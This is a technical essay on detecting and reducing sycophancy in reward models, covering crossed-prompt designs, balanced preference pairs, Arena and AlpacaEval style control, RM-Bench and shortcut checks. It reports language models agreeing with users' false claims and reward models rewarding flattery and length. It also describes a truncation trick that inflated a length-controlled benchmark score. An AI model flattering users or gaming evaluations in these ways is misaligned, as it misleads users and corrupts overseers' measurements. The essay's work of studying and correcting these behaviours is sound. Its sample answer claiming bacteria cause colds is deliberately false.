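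*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) applied the same logic to a chatbot, asking a small Llama model about 25 topics with the user taking each side in turn. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user preferred books to films, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred films, so it had a stable preference for books. Testing only the first side would have made that preference look like sycophancy. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model mostly agreed with whichever side the user took.

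The cancellation removes surface features completely, but other effects can remain in g. If prompt Q were a question and the reward model preferred longer answers to questions, some of its length preference would count as agreement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that phrasing the user's message as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy. The two prompts should therefore differ in as few words as possible, as P and Q do. Usefulness is harder to exclude, because telling someone who already doubts antibiotics that the drugs won't work adds little. A reward model that deducts points for repeating what the user knows will appear less sycophantic than it is.

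The answers must also make sense under both prompts. "You're absolutely right that antibiotics will clear up your cold" makes no sense as a reply to Q. The crossed design can therefore test agreement with a stated view, but not flattery that refers to that view.

A split like the one between s and g also appears in work on training. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models to rely more on information tied to the prompt and less on features that could appear under any prompt, such as length and an overly agreeable tone. This should help against generic gushing. But agreement with the user's view depends on the prompt, so there is no obvious reason the method would remove it.

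Fein and colleagues removed nearly all surface differences by using templates. After a user suggested an answer to a multiple-choice question, reward models compared two replies that both began "The answer is", one ending with the user's choice and the other with a different choice. On school mathematics, the five reward models preferred the user's wrong answer in 25% to 87% of the cases they would otherwise have got right. Length, layout and tone can't explain that, so some reward models favour agreement itself. The drawback is that real assistants rarely give such bare answers.

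### Why crossing is not enough for training

A design that isolates agreement in a test may not teach a reward model to ignore agreement. Suppose the developer marks the honest answer, H, as chosen under both prompts, and let c = s(H) − s(F). H then leads by c − k under P and by c + k under Q.

Crossing helps somewhat. With prompt P alone, a reward model could fit the data by making k negative, which favours disagreement. With both prompts and a fixed c, the best fit is k = 0. But the data do not determine what produces c. If H is always longer, or is the only answer containing "not", a reward model can score H four points higher for that reason and give it a 98% chance of being preferred under both prompts, without using the content of either prompt.

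Such a cue also weakens the training signal that would reduce the reward model's preference for agreement. Training minimises a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability given to the chosen answer. Suppose the reward model starts with k = 1. If c is 0, reducing k to 0 lowers the combined loss on the two prompts by 0.24. If a surface cue has already pushed c to 4, the same change lowers the loss by only 0.019.

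The remedy is to vary which claim is true as well as what the user believes. Antibiotics don't cure colds, but they do work against strep throat, a bacterial infection. Combining the two illnesses with the two views gives four cases:

| | User is sure antibiotics will work | User is sure they won't |
|---|---|---|
| **Cold** | choose "will not" (disagrees) | choose "will not" (agrees) |
| **Confirmed strep throat** | choose "will" (agrees) | choose "will" (disagrees) |

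The rules "prefer agreement", "prefer disagreement" and "prefer the answer containing 'not'" each give the right choice in two of the four cases, while knowing what antibiotics do gives the right choice in all four.

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of this arrangement. It turned examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, a fictional professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the model learned to answer according to whether the claim was true. The model trained on single example answers, not preference pairs. Every answer read "I believe the best answer is (A)" or "(B)", so length and tone could not vary.

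After this training, four Flan-PaLM models from Google repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer. On 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, the three larger models were almost always right even when the user endorsed the sum. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began agreeing with every false sum. Because all the sums were false, a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%. The balanced training data make that explanation unlikely, but the test can't rule it out.

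Wei and colleagues also found that a model must already be able to identify which claims are true. They asked each model about the claims without any user opinion and removed the ones it got wrong. A model with 62 billion parameters was almost perfect with this filter but behaved erratically without it. Preference pairs have the same requirement. If a reward model can't identify what causes colds, it has no visible pattern to learn from pairs in which agreement wins half the time and loses the other half. The developer should therefore test it first on the facts alone.

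### Pairs in which the user is right

If agreement loses in every pair, a model can fit the pairs by always disagreeing. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) shows how much damage this can do. The researchers made preference pairs from conversations in which language models tried to persuade one another about trivia. Some pairs rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, and others rewarded accepting a correction. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

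| Training pairs | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Resisting and accepting, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |

Training only on resistance made the model much worse at accepting corrections. In the 70-billion-parameter version, acceptance fell from 61.5% to 13.7%. Balanced training did better on both measures, so including pairs where the user was right did not weaken resistance to false claims.

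Buchan found a similar problem when he steered a model along the direction from agreement to disagreement in its activations. This reduced sycophantic agreement, but it also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 20%. A test using only false claims would have missed this, because the model already rejected almost all of them.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) builds preference pairs around a user's opinion. When the opinion is wrong, the chosen answer corrects it and the rejected answer agrees. When the opinion is right, the chosen answer agrees and the rejected answer disagrees. The experiment used 1,000 such pairs per model. As a control, the researchers also trained on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled, to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of further training on the same texts.

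Balance does not guarantee success. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that making a model less likely to give in without evidence often reduces justified changes of mind too, even when training targets both behaviours. The two appear to rely on overlapping parts of the network.

Supplying the evidence in the prompt could make the distinction clearer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined three levels of pressure from a user claiming authority with two passages of evidence that supported opposite conclusions. The model's answer should follow the evidence and ignore the pressure. In the antibiotics example, the prompt could include a throat swab that is positive for strep in one version and negative in the other, while the user insists in both, "As a nurse, I know antibiotics will work." The reward model would then need less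 prior knowledge of the facts, although it would still have to understand the evidence.

### Four versions of each answer

Crossing the user's views does nothing to separate agreement from warmth within the answers. For that, the developer needs four versions of each answer, made by combining either of two openings with either of two verdicts:

| Part | Version | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Warm | "Colds are miserable, and I hope you feel better soon!" |
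| Opening | Plain | "Colds are common, and adults often catch several every year." |
| Verdict | Corrects | "Antibiotics will not clear up your cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act only on bacteria. Rest and drink plenty of water." |
| Verdict | Agrees | "Antibiotics will soon clear up your cold, because bacteria cause colds and antibiotics act directly on bacteria. Rest and drink plenty of water." |

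Each opening has 10 words and each verdict has 23, so all four combinations have 33. Without the sentence saying that colds are common, the warm versions would be longer, and the reward model could respond to length instead of warmth. The warm opening expresses sympathy but does not praise the plan. Isley and colleagues' receptive rewrites suggest that language models can write warm corrections like these without changing the verdict.

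A correcting version can be paired with an agreeing one in four ways. Let *a* be the points a reward model deducts for false agreement and *b* the points it deducts for warmth. The last two columns show how confident two reward models would be in the chosen answer.

| Chosen | Rejected | Lead | If *a* = 4, *b* = 0 | If *a* = 0, *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm correction | Warm agreement | *a* | 98% | 50% |
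| Plain correction | Plain agreement | *a* | 98% | 50% |
| Plain correction | Warm agreement | *a* + *b* | 98% | 98% |
| Warm correction | Plain agreement | *a* − *b* | 98% | 2% |

As with the compliments earlier, a dataset that only compares plain corrections with warm agreement can't distinguish the two reward models, but the full set can.

The four versions are also useful for testing. The quantity

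[R(warm agreement) − R(warm correction)] − [R(plain agreement) − R(plain correction)]

is zero if warmth and agreement contribute separately to the score. A positive value means that the reward model is more tolerant of false agreement when the answer is warm. Matching the tone within each pair would hide this unless the developer compared warm pairs with plain ones.

To discourage undeserved praise as well, the developer needs some pairs of honest answers that differ only in a compliment such as "Great thinking".

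This design requires many pairs per topic. Two illnesses, two user views and four combinations of tone make 16 pairs, all about what antibiotics do. At that rate, a set of 1,000 pairs would cover only about 63 topics, whereas ordinary pairs could each cover a different one.

### Keeping the edits varied

Low variety can undo the benefits of careful matching. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied the minimally edited texts that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They compared edited data with ordinary data on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets of 1,400 examples each.

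Models trained only on edits that inserted words scored 67.8% on examples in which the editor had replaced a word, while models trained on ordinary data scored 75.2%. On examples edited by negation, they scored 55.0% and 69.3%, respectively. A feature that no edit changes is the same on both sides of every pair, so the model learns to treat it as irrelevant. Adding more types of edit, with the same number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

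The edits also strengthened a shortcut that models already used, relying on words like "not" to detect contradiction, because editors often created contradictions by adding a negation. On a test in which negation did not signal contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. These were small models from 2019 or earlier, and the size of the drop may not carry over to current reward models. But a reward model could learn the same shortcut from the antibiotics near miss, since the most obvious edit is to delete "not".

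Writers can make an answer approval-seeking in many other ways. It can endorse the false claim, help with the plan without mentioning that it won't work, bury the correction among minor remarks, or weaken "will not" to "may not". Each form needs its own matched honest answer. *CORE* (2022), which presents a way of generating edited text, suggests two useful measurements. Edit distance measures how much the two versions differ, and self-BLEU measures how much the wording repeats across the whole set. A developer wants both to be low, but tightly constrained edits tend to resemble one another.

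Controlled pairs can also be unnatural. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that edits which separate content from length may produce text a model would seldom write. For instance, a capable assistant is unlikely to say that bacteria cause colds. A reward model trained on such errors might learn to spot crude mistakes but still reward an answer that encourages the user's plan without stating anything false. The set should therefore still include naturally written pairs, though they are harder to match.

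### One generator and blind raters

Both answers should come from the same generator. If one model writes the honest answers and another writes the flattering ones, every difference between the models' writing habits becomes a confound. Varying the instructions, as Shapira and colleagues did, can still introduce differences in style, so it helps to give both sides the same detailed rules on length, layout and greeting, and change only the line about the verdict. A shared generator may still pass its own leanings on to the model trained on the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this can happen even through neutral data.

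Software can check whether the verdicts differ. Mohsin and colleagues used a small model that estimates whether one text contradicts another. They required a contradiction score of at least 0.40 and discarded any group that still failed after five new attempts. The 800 groups they accepted averaged 0.957. This confirms that the verdicts are opposed, but the answers can still differ in length and warmth.

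A reward model can help find those other differences. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises formatting, wordiness and tone in the chosen answer but not the rejected one, then records how far the reward model's preference shifts and whether it reverses. A reversal suggests that the preference depended on style. But because only one answer is rewritten, the reversal could also be caused by quirks the rewriter introduces. RATE's second rewrite addresses this problem.

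People should make the final check without knowing which answer is marked as chosen. One group can see the two answers in random order, without the user's message, and say which is warmer, more detailed or better written. If the answers are well matched, the votes should split about evenly on each question. But most people know that antibiotics don't cure colds, and they may call the true answer better written because it is true. Hiding the words that reveal the verdict would reduce this effect. A second group should see the user's message and the full answers and decide which answer endorses the user's claim. Nearly all of them should agree.

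The number of pairs they check matters because an imbalance as small as the 58–42 split in Zhao and colleagues' length data can bias a reward model. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so a similar split in warmth could easily be mistaken for an even one. Detecting an imbalance of that size four times out of five takes about 300 pairs for each kind of prompt.

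## How does style-controlled scoring work, and what can it not correct?

Style-controlled scoring works on existing votes, so a developer can use it when the pairs can't be rebuilt. For example, the developer may have inherited a million votes on answers that no one matched for length or tone, from people who won't vote again. The method estimates how strongly each surface feature was associated with winning, then estimates what the preference would have been if the two answers had been alike in those features.

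### Arena's regression

Chatbot Arena, which now goes by the name Arena, ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to its visitors' votes, with one strength per model instead of one score per answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the research group that then ran the site added style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of lists, and its coefficient γ sets how much that difference counts. Arena fits the strengths and coefficients together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. It then ranks the models by β alone, as if their answers all had the same length and layout.

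The differences are relative:

z = normalize((f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)),

where f is the token count or the number of lists, headers or bold phrases. Because the formula divides by the combined length, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 before normalising, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times.

The adjustment changed some models' rankings substantially in 2024. Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

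In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the style controls. A Gemini model classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories. The researchers fitted the votes twice, once with every style term and once with only emojis and tone.

| Feature | Coefficient, all style terms | Coefficient, emojis and tone only |
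|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | |
| Headers | 0.029 | |
| Lists | 0.020 | |
| Bold | 0.014 | |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length has the largest coefficient of the style features, at 0.238. It also had the largest in 2024, at 0.249. If two equally strong models give answers that differ only in length, and the first answer is one unit higher on the length term, its chance of winning is σ(0.238), or about 56%, instead of 50%. If the first model would win 70% of the time at equal length, the same unit would raise that to about 75%.

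The number of words in a unit is unclear because LMSYS does not define "normalize". The word usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which would make a unit a typical length difference in Arena's data. In the antibiotics pair, the answers have 41 and 23 words, so the difference divided by the total is 18/64, or 0.28. If the standard deviation were also 0.28 (an invented figure), the longer answer would have the 56% chance. If Arena used the ratio without rescaling it, the chance would be 52%. Converting the 0.238 into a bonus per word therefore requires knowing the spread of lengths in the votes.

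Tone looks much more powerful in the raw votes than in the coefficients. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for which models write cheerfully or how long their answers are. The regression does, and the two columns of the table show part of the difference this makes. The gap between the very positive and neutral coefficients is 0.088 when the formula includes only emojis and tone, and 0.054 when it also includes length and layout, so nearly 40% of the gap was associated with those other features. In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, the coefficient for lists similarly dropped from 0.111 when the formula adjusted only for layout to 0.031 when it also adjusted for length.

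These preferences may not be universal. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A single coefficient for tone averages over those requests and ordinary ones.

### What Arena has changed since

Arena has logged every change to its ranking method since July 2025, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Up to late October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no change to the style features themselves. In August 2025, however, Arena stopped applying style control by default on its leaderboard for search assistants, because it had noticed that style affects votes differently there. Coefficients from one kind of question may therefore not suit another.

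In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models, and voters in those contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. The fit now estimates both effects and removes them from the models' estimated strengths, as it does with length.

Style control corrects the ranking but doesn't change the votes, which matters to anyone who trains on them. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on Arena users' preferences. A reward model fitted to unadjusted votes would learn any preference for length in them, even if the leaderboard had corrected for it. But developers can fit the adjusted formula to other preference pairs, because Arena, then called LMArena, published its ranking code.

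### Setting the length difference to zero

AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, had a worse length problem than Arena, because a language model did the voting. GPT-4 Turbo compared each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, which GPT-4 Turbo had also written. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this formula to its verdicts:

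P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

The θ terms are the strengths of the chatbot m and the baseline b. In the length term, Δ is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and tanh flattens the curve so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The researchers get the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the instructions.

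They tested the correction by asking the same models for concise or detailed answers. The win rates below are from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models, but they show what the correction does.

| Model | Concise answers, before / after correction | Normal answers, before / after | Detailed answers, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9% / 41.9% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 64.3% / 51.6% |
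| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% / 21.6% | 15.8% / 30.2% | 23.2% / 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 18.2% | 15.7% / 25.3% | 24.4% / 30.3% |

Some sensitivity to length remained after length control. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one small model's length-controlled win rate still moved between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed, and treats this as evidence that developers can manipulate the score. That conclusion may be too harsh, because a model told to be as brief as possible leaves things out, and a fair judge should mark it down for some of those omissions. Nobody knows how much of GPT-4 Turbo's remaining drop from 50.0% to 41.9% is due to leftover bias and how much is due to missing content.

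Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with Arena's ordinary ranking. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Arena's voters also favor longer answers, so the closer match suggests that length had affected GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than it affects people's. It can't show that the corrected score is free of any preference for length.

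The correction also created a new way to cheat. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where they were already much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, but the formula attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. That prediction was an extrapolation, because the data contained no bad answers of normal length. The model's win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large length coefficients, which the published version includes, brought it down to 12.2%.

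### Controlling style in the test itself

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests each answer in three styles, so there is no need to guess how it would score in a different one. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in the same three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. A reward model compares every right version with every wrong version, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy is measured on the three comparisons in which the styles match, easy accuracy on the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy on the three in which the wrong answer does.

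In 2024 the reward model with the best average, a Skywork model, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 74.7% on normal ones. On hard ones, where the wrong answer looked better, it scored 46.6%, which is worse than chance. SOLAR, a chat model that the researchers used as a reward model, scored higher on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), so it must have been biased towards plainer answers. An average over the three levels doesn't show either bias.

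Reward models still often get hard comparisons wrong. In September 2026, *BiasReducer* reported uncorrected hard accuracies of 45% to 60% for five reward models, four of them from 2024. However, scores for the same model can differ between papers. One Mistral model has a hard accuracy of 34.9% in the original benchmark and 44.6% in *BiasReducer*, presumably because the two papers average over the prompts differently.

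RM-Bench also assumes that correctness should outweigh everything else. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, which cut the correct answers in the general-knowledge part from about 350 tokens to 40. A hard comparison there can set a correct 40-token answer against one of nearly 500 tokens that contains a planted error. Most people would want the correct answer to a medical question, but someone reading about the history of a sandwich might reasonably choose the fuller answer, and the benchmark would count that as bias.

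### Subtracting a length trend from the scores

Developers can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. The crudest way is to deduct a fixed amount per character, but reward models use different scales, so a deduction that is right for one can be far too small for another. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the deduction from the scores themselves. They assume that

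r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x)),

where r is the score the reward model gives, r* is the score it ought to give, c is a feature such as length, and b is a bias that depends only on that feature. They plot score against length for a large batch of answers and fit a smooth curve by locally weighted regression, which draws the curve at each length mainly from answers of similar length. The corrected score is whatever remains after subtracting the curve.

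Suppose, using invented scores, that the approval-seeking answer about antibiotics is about 41 words long and scores 2.0, while the honest one is about 23 words long and scores 1.7. If answers of those lengths average 1.6 and 1.0 respectively, subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of 0.4 and 0.7, so the honest answer wins.

Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.29 to 0.02. The best variant, which applied a fixed deduction and then subtracted the curve, raised accuracy on the general test RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. Correcting for the number of lists and other formatting instead of length raised accuracy by just under two points.

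The correlation was bound to fall because the subtraction removes it. Whether the corrected scores are better depends on Huang and colleagues' stated assumption that true quality does not, on average, depend on the feature. If longer answers really are better in some batch of data, the curve includes that advantage and the subtraction removes it.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried the correction on RM-Bench:

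| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length trend subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length trend subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

The correction nearly closed the gap between GRM's easy and hard accuracies, reducing it from 41 points to less than three. FsfairX went from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones, and its hard accuracy is now 20 points above its easy accuracy. Its overall score barely changed, so the reversal is not visible from that score alone.

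The overshoot may come from fitting one curve to all prompts. RM-Bench's concise answers average about 25 tokens for safety questions and 500 for programming. If a reward model tends to score programming answers higher, the fitted curve will include that difference as an effect of length, and the correction will deduct too much from the longer of two answers to the same question. Fitting a separate curve for each kind of prompt would test this.

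If the same formula used the number of compliments as the feature c, it could remove a correct penalty for approval-seeking. Suppose a reward model has learned to score flattery lower. Its scores will fall as compliments increase, the curve will include that fall, and subtracting the curve will cancel the penalty.

### When length is part of the quality

Of the methods here, only RM-Bench starts from answers whose length was assigned. LMSYS acknowledges that its estimates are observational and gives an example of how they could be wrong. On a reasoning question, writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression attributes the resulting wins to length, so a model that explains its steps loses some of the credit for doing so.

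Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard that uses a regression like Arena's, with terms for length, formatting and loading time. People preferred the slower answers. Scale AI suspects that users take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured cause could also explain the pattern. For example, models that reason at length before answering are slow and sometimes better. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. That drop is a fair correction if users were responding only to the wait, but if the thinking improved the answers, the adjustment removed part of what it was meant to measure. In Scale AI's data, thinking helped on the harder prompts and made little difference on the rest, so the adjustment may have removed both a bias and a real improvement.

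In the same report, adjustment is most useful for models such as OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text because of how their programming interface worked, while other models returned formatted text. Formatting is a poor measure of what o3 knows, and adjusting for it alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

Bu and colleagues argue that the correction for length should depend on the question. For example, someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old usually wants more detail than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT with two corrections that treat all prompts alike. One balances the data by length, as Singhal and colleagues had done. The other, ODIN, splits the score into a length part and a quality part. Their own method also splits the score, but then adds the length part back with a weight that depends on the prompt.

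| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Weight depends on the prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both uniform corrections lowered accuracy and more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. But Bu and colleagues labelled the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, without checking what length each prompt called for. Any reward model that stops favouring length will do worse where the longer answer won and better where it lost, even if no prompt calls for length. The errors on the two groups of pairs therefore don't establish that prompts differ in the length they call for.

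Two other results support the argument better. On forum questions, the link between length and human ratings varied by category, and the prompt-dependent model's reliance on length tracked this variation more closely than ODIN's did. The researchers also trained language models on each set of scores and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a model trained on the standard scores. The ODIN-trained model lost slightly more often than it won (31% to 28%), while the model trained with prompt-dependent weights won 37% and lost 28%. The latter's answers were shorter than the standard model's, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its wins.

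Prompt-dependent weights also have a weakness when the data contain flattery, because they are learned from the raters' choices. If raters choose long, gushing answers whenever someone shares a poem, the reward model will learn to favor longer answers to prompts that contain poems.

### When the adjustment removes the target

Tone is a harder case than length, because undeserved praise is arguably part of approval-seeking itself. Suppose a developer has pairs with one approval-seeking and one honest answer each, and wants to know how much raters favour the first. The regression is

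P(approval-seeking answer chosen) = σ(s + γ_L · L + γ_T · T),

where L is how much longer the approval-seeking answer is and T is how much more praise it contains. The coefficient s is the preference that remains when the two answers are equal in both.

The numbers that follow are invented. Let s be 0.05, γ_L 0.2 and γ_T 0.5, and let the approval-seeking answers have 0.7 units more praise on average. In one dataset they are a unit longer on average, and in another they are a unit shorter. Leaving a feature out of the regression adds roughly its coefficient times its average difference to s. (The sum is only approximate in a logistic model, and it assumes that length and praise do not otherwise vary together.)

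| Terms in the regression | Estimate of s, approval-seeking answers longer | Estimate of s, approval-seeking answers shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-seeking only | 0.60 (65% chosen) | 0.20 (55%) |
| Plus length | 0.40 (60%) | 0.40 (60%) |
| Plus length and praise | 0.05 (51%) | 0.05 (51%) |

Adding length as a control lowers the estimate where length had inflated it and raises it where length had hidden the preference, so the two datasets now agree. Adding praise as a control makes the preference almost vanish. A developer could therefore use the same votes to report either that raters choose approval-seeking responses 60% of the time (second-to-last row) or that they barely reward approval-seeking (last row).

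The last row is suited to testing whether raters favour a bare endorsement of a false claim over a correction when both contain equal praise. It can't show whether raters reward flattery, because it subtracts the effect of flattery. Developers can include friendliness in the regression as a surface feature if it implies nothing about the user's judgement. They should leave out undeserved praise or report its coefficient as part of the result.

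Arena's tone categories can't separate cheerfulness from praise for the user. Its instructions to the classifier define a very positive tone as enthusiastic and cheerful but also as "highly encouraging", which would cover "well done for acting so quickly". This matters little for a leaderboard, since a model that wins votes by gushing probably should lose some credit. But Arena's adjustment has no term for agreement, so any votes a model wins by calmly agreeing with a false claim still count towards its strength.

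Even adjusting for length can remove some of the effect of flattery. The approval-seeking answer about antibiotics is 18 words longer than the honest one, and the two compliments at its start account for nine of those words. If raters like the compliments, the regression may count some of that preference as an effect of length.

### When there is nothing to compare

Whatever terms the model includes, it cannot separate a feature's effect from the target's if the two never vary independently. When every approval-seeking answer has one compliment and no honest answer has any, the votes determine only the sum s + γ_T. This is the same ambiguity that let three reward functions tie on such pairs. A fitting program that penalises large coefficients will still return separate values for s and γ_T, usually by splitting the sum equally, and they will look as precise as any others in the output.

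A few exceptions don't help much. If 950 of 1,000 pairs follow the pattern and 50 have no compliment in either answer, the estimate of s depends on those 50, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish the 60% in the table from the 51%. Another 150 pairs without compliments would halve the margin.

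## How can one check what a trained preference has learned?

A reward model trained on pairs like these will still learn some penalty for compliments and some for false agreement, and its accuracy on more pairs of the same kind won't show how large each penalty is. A developer can look for shortcuts in the data before training, then test whether the finished reward model uses them. The early checks take little work, and a bad result can prevent a wasted training run.

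### Length alone, then every surface feature

The simplest check uses only word counts. With the two answers in random order, the developer fits

P(answer 1 is the chosen one) = σ(w · (len(y₁) − len(y₂)))

to most of the pairs and tests it on the rest. On the original antibiotics set, this formula would be right about 80% of the time. Any score clearly above 50% counts against the intended reading, because a word count carries no information about whether an answer endorses a claim. Even a score in the high fifties is a warning, since a pattern that weak was enough to tie scores to length in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment. The developer should also fit w separately for each kind of prompt, because opposite patterns can cancel out.

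A length check misses other surface differences between chosen and rejected answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that in RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the chosen answers to mathematics questions put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". The next step is therefore to use a classifier with every surface feature the developer can count.

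TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, shows why it is risky to check only for length. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version that pairs one right answer with one wrong answer. It reports that the wrong answers were chosen to be similar to the right ones in format and length where possible.

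*Judging by the Cover* (2026) then tested the two-answer version with six features: whether an answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length, its average word length, and how varied its words are. A logistic regression using only these features, without the questions, distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Most of the signal came from negation, since 25% of true answers open with one, compared with 6% of false answers. Pairs about approval-seeking are prone to the same problem, because an honest reply to a mistaken user often starts with "No".

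It is hard to remove a confound by deleting the offending pairs. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, warn that removing every example in which "no" signals one label leaves "no" as a signal for the other labels. *Judging by the Cover* deals with this by refitting the classifier after each deletion. It measures success by AUC, the chance that a random true answer scores above a random false one. Refitting lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528, where 0.5 is chance, but kept only 476 of the 790 pairs. Deleting in a fixed order never got below 0.583. Because refitting discards 40% of a small handmade set, a developer would often do better to write the missing kind of pair, such as pairs whose honest answer begins with "Yes".

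### Hiding the prompt

A developer can also give a classifier the full text of both answers but not the user's message. This test comes from work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It was right 67.0% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 34.3% of the time. The classifier did better because the workers relied on habits, often contradicting a caption with "nobody" or "sleeping". They also wrote about cats, probably because so many of the captions described dogs.

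Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. On six of them, their model did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came on datasets where people had written sentences on request, which is also how developers usually obtain approval-seeking answers.

Having a language model write the sentences doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on sentences written by people. If a developer has a second model write the test pairs, those pairs may therefore contain the same giveaways as the first model's.

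Hiding the user's message from a classifier is a suitable check for approval-seeking because whether an answer seeks approval depends on what the user said. "Antibiotics will clear it up" pleases a user who believes it and contradicts one who doesn't. If the classifier can still pick out the honest answer, it must be using something other than agreement with the user.

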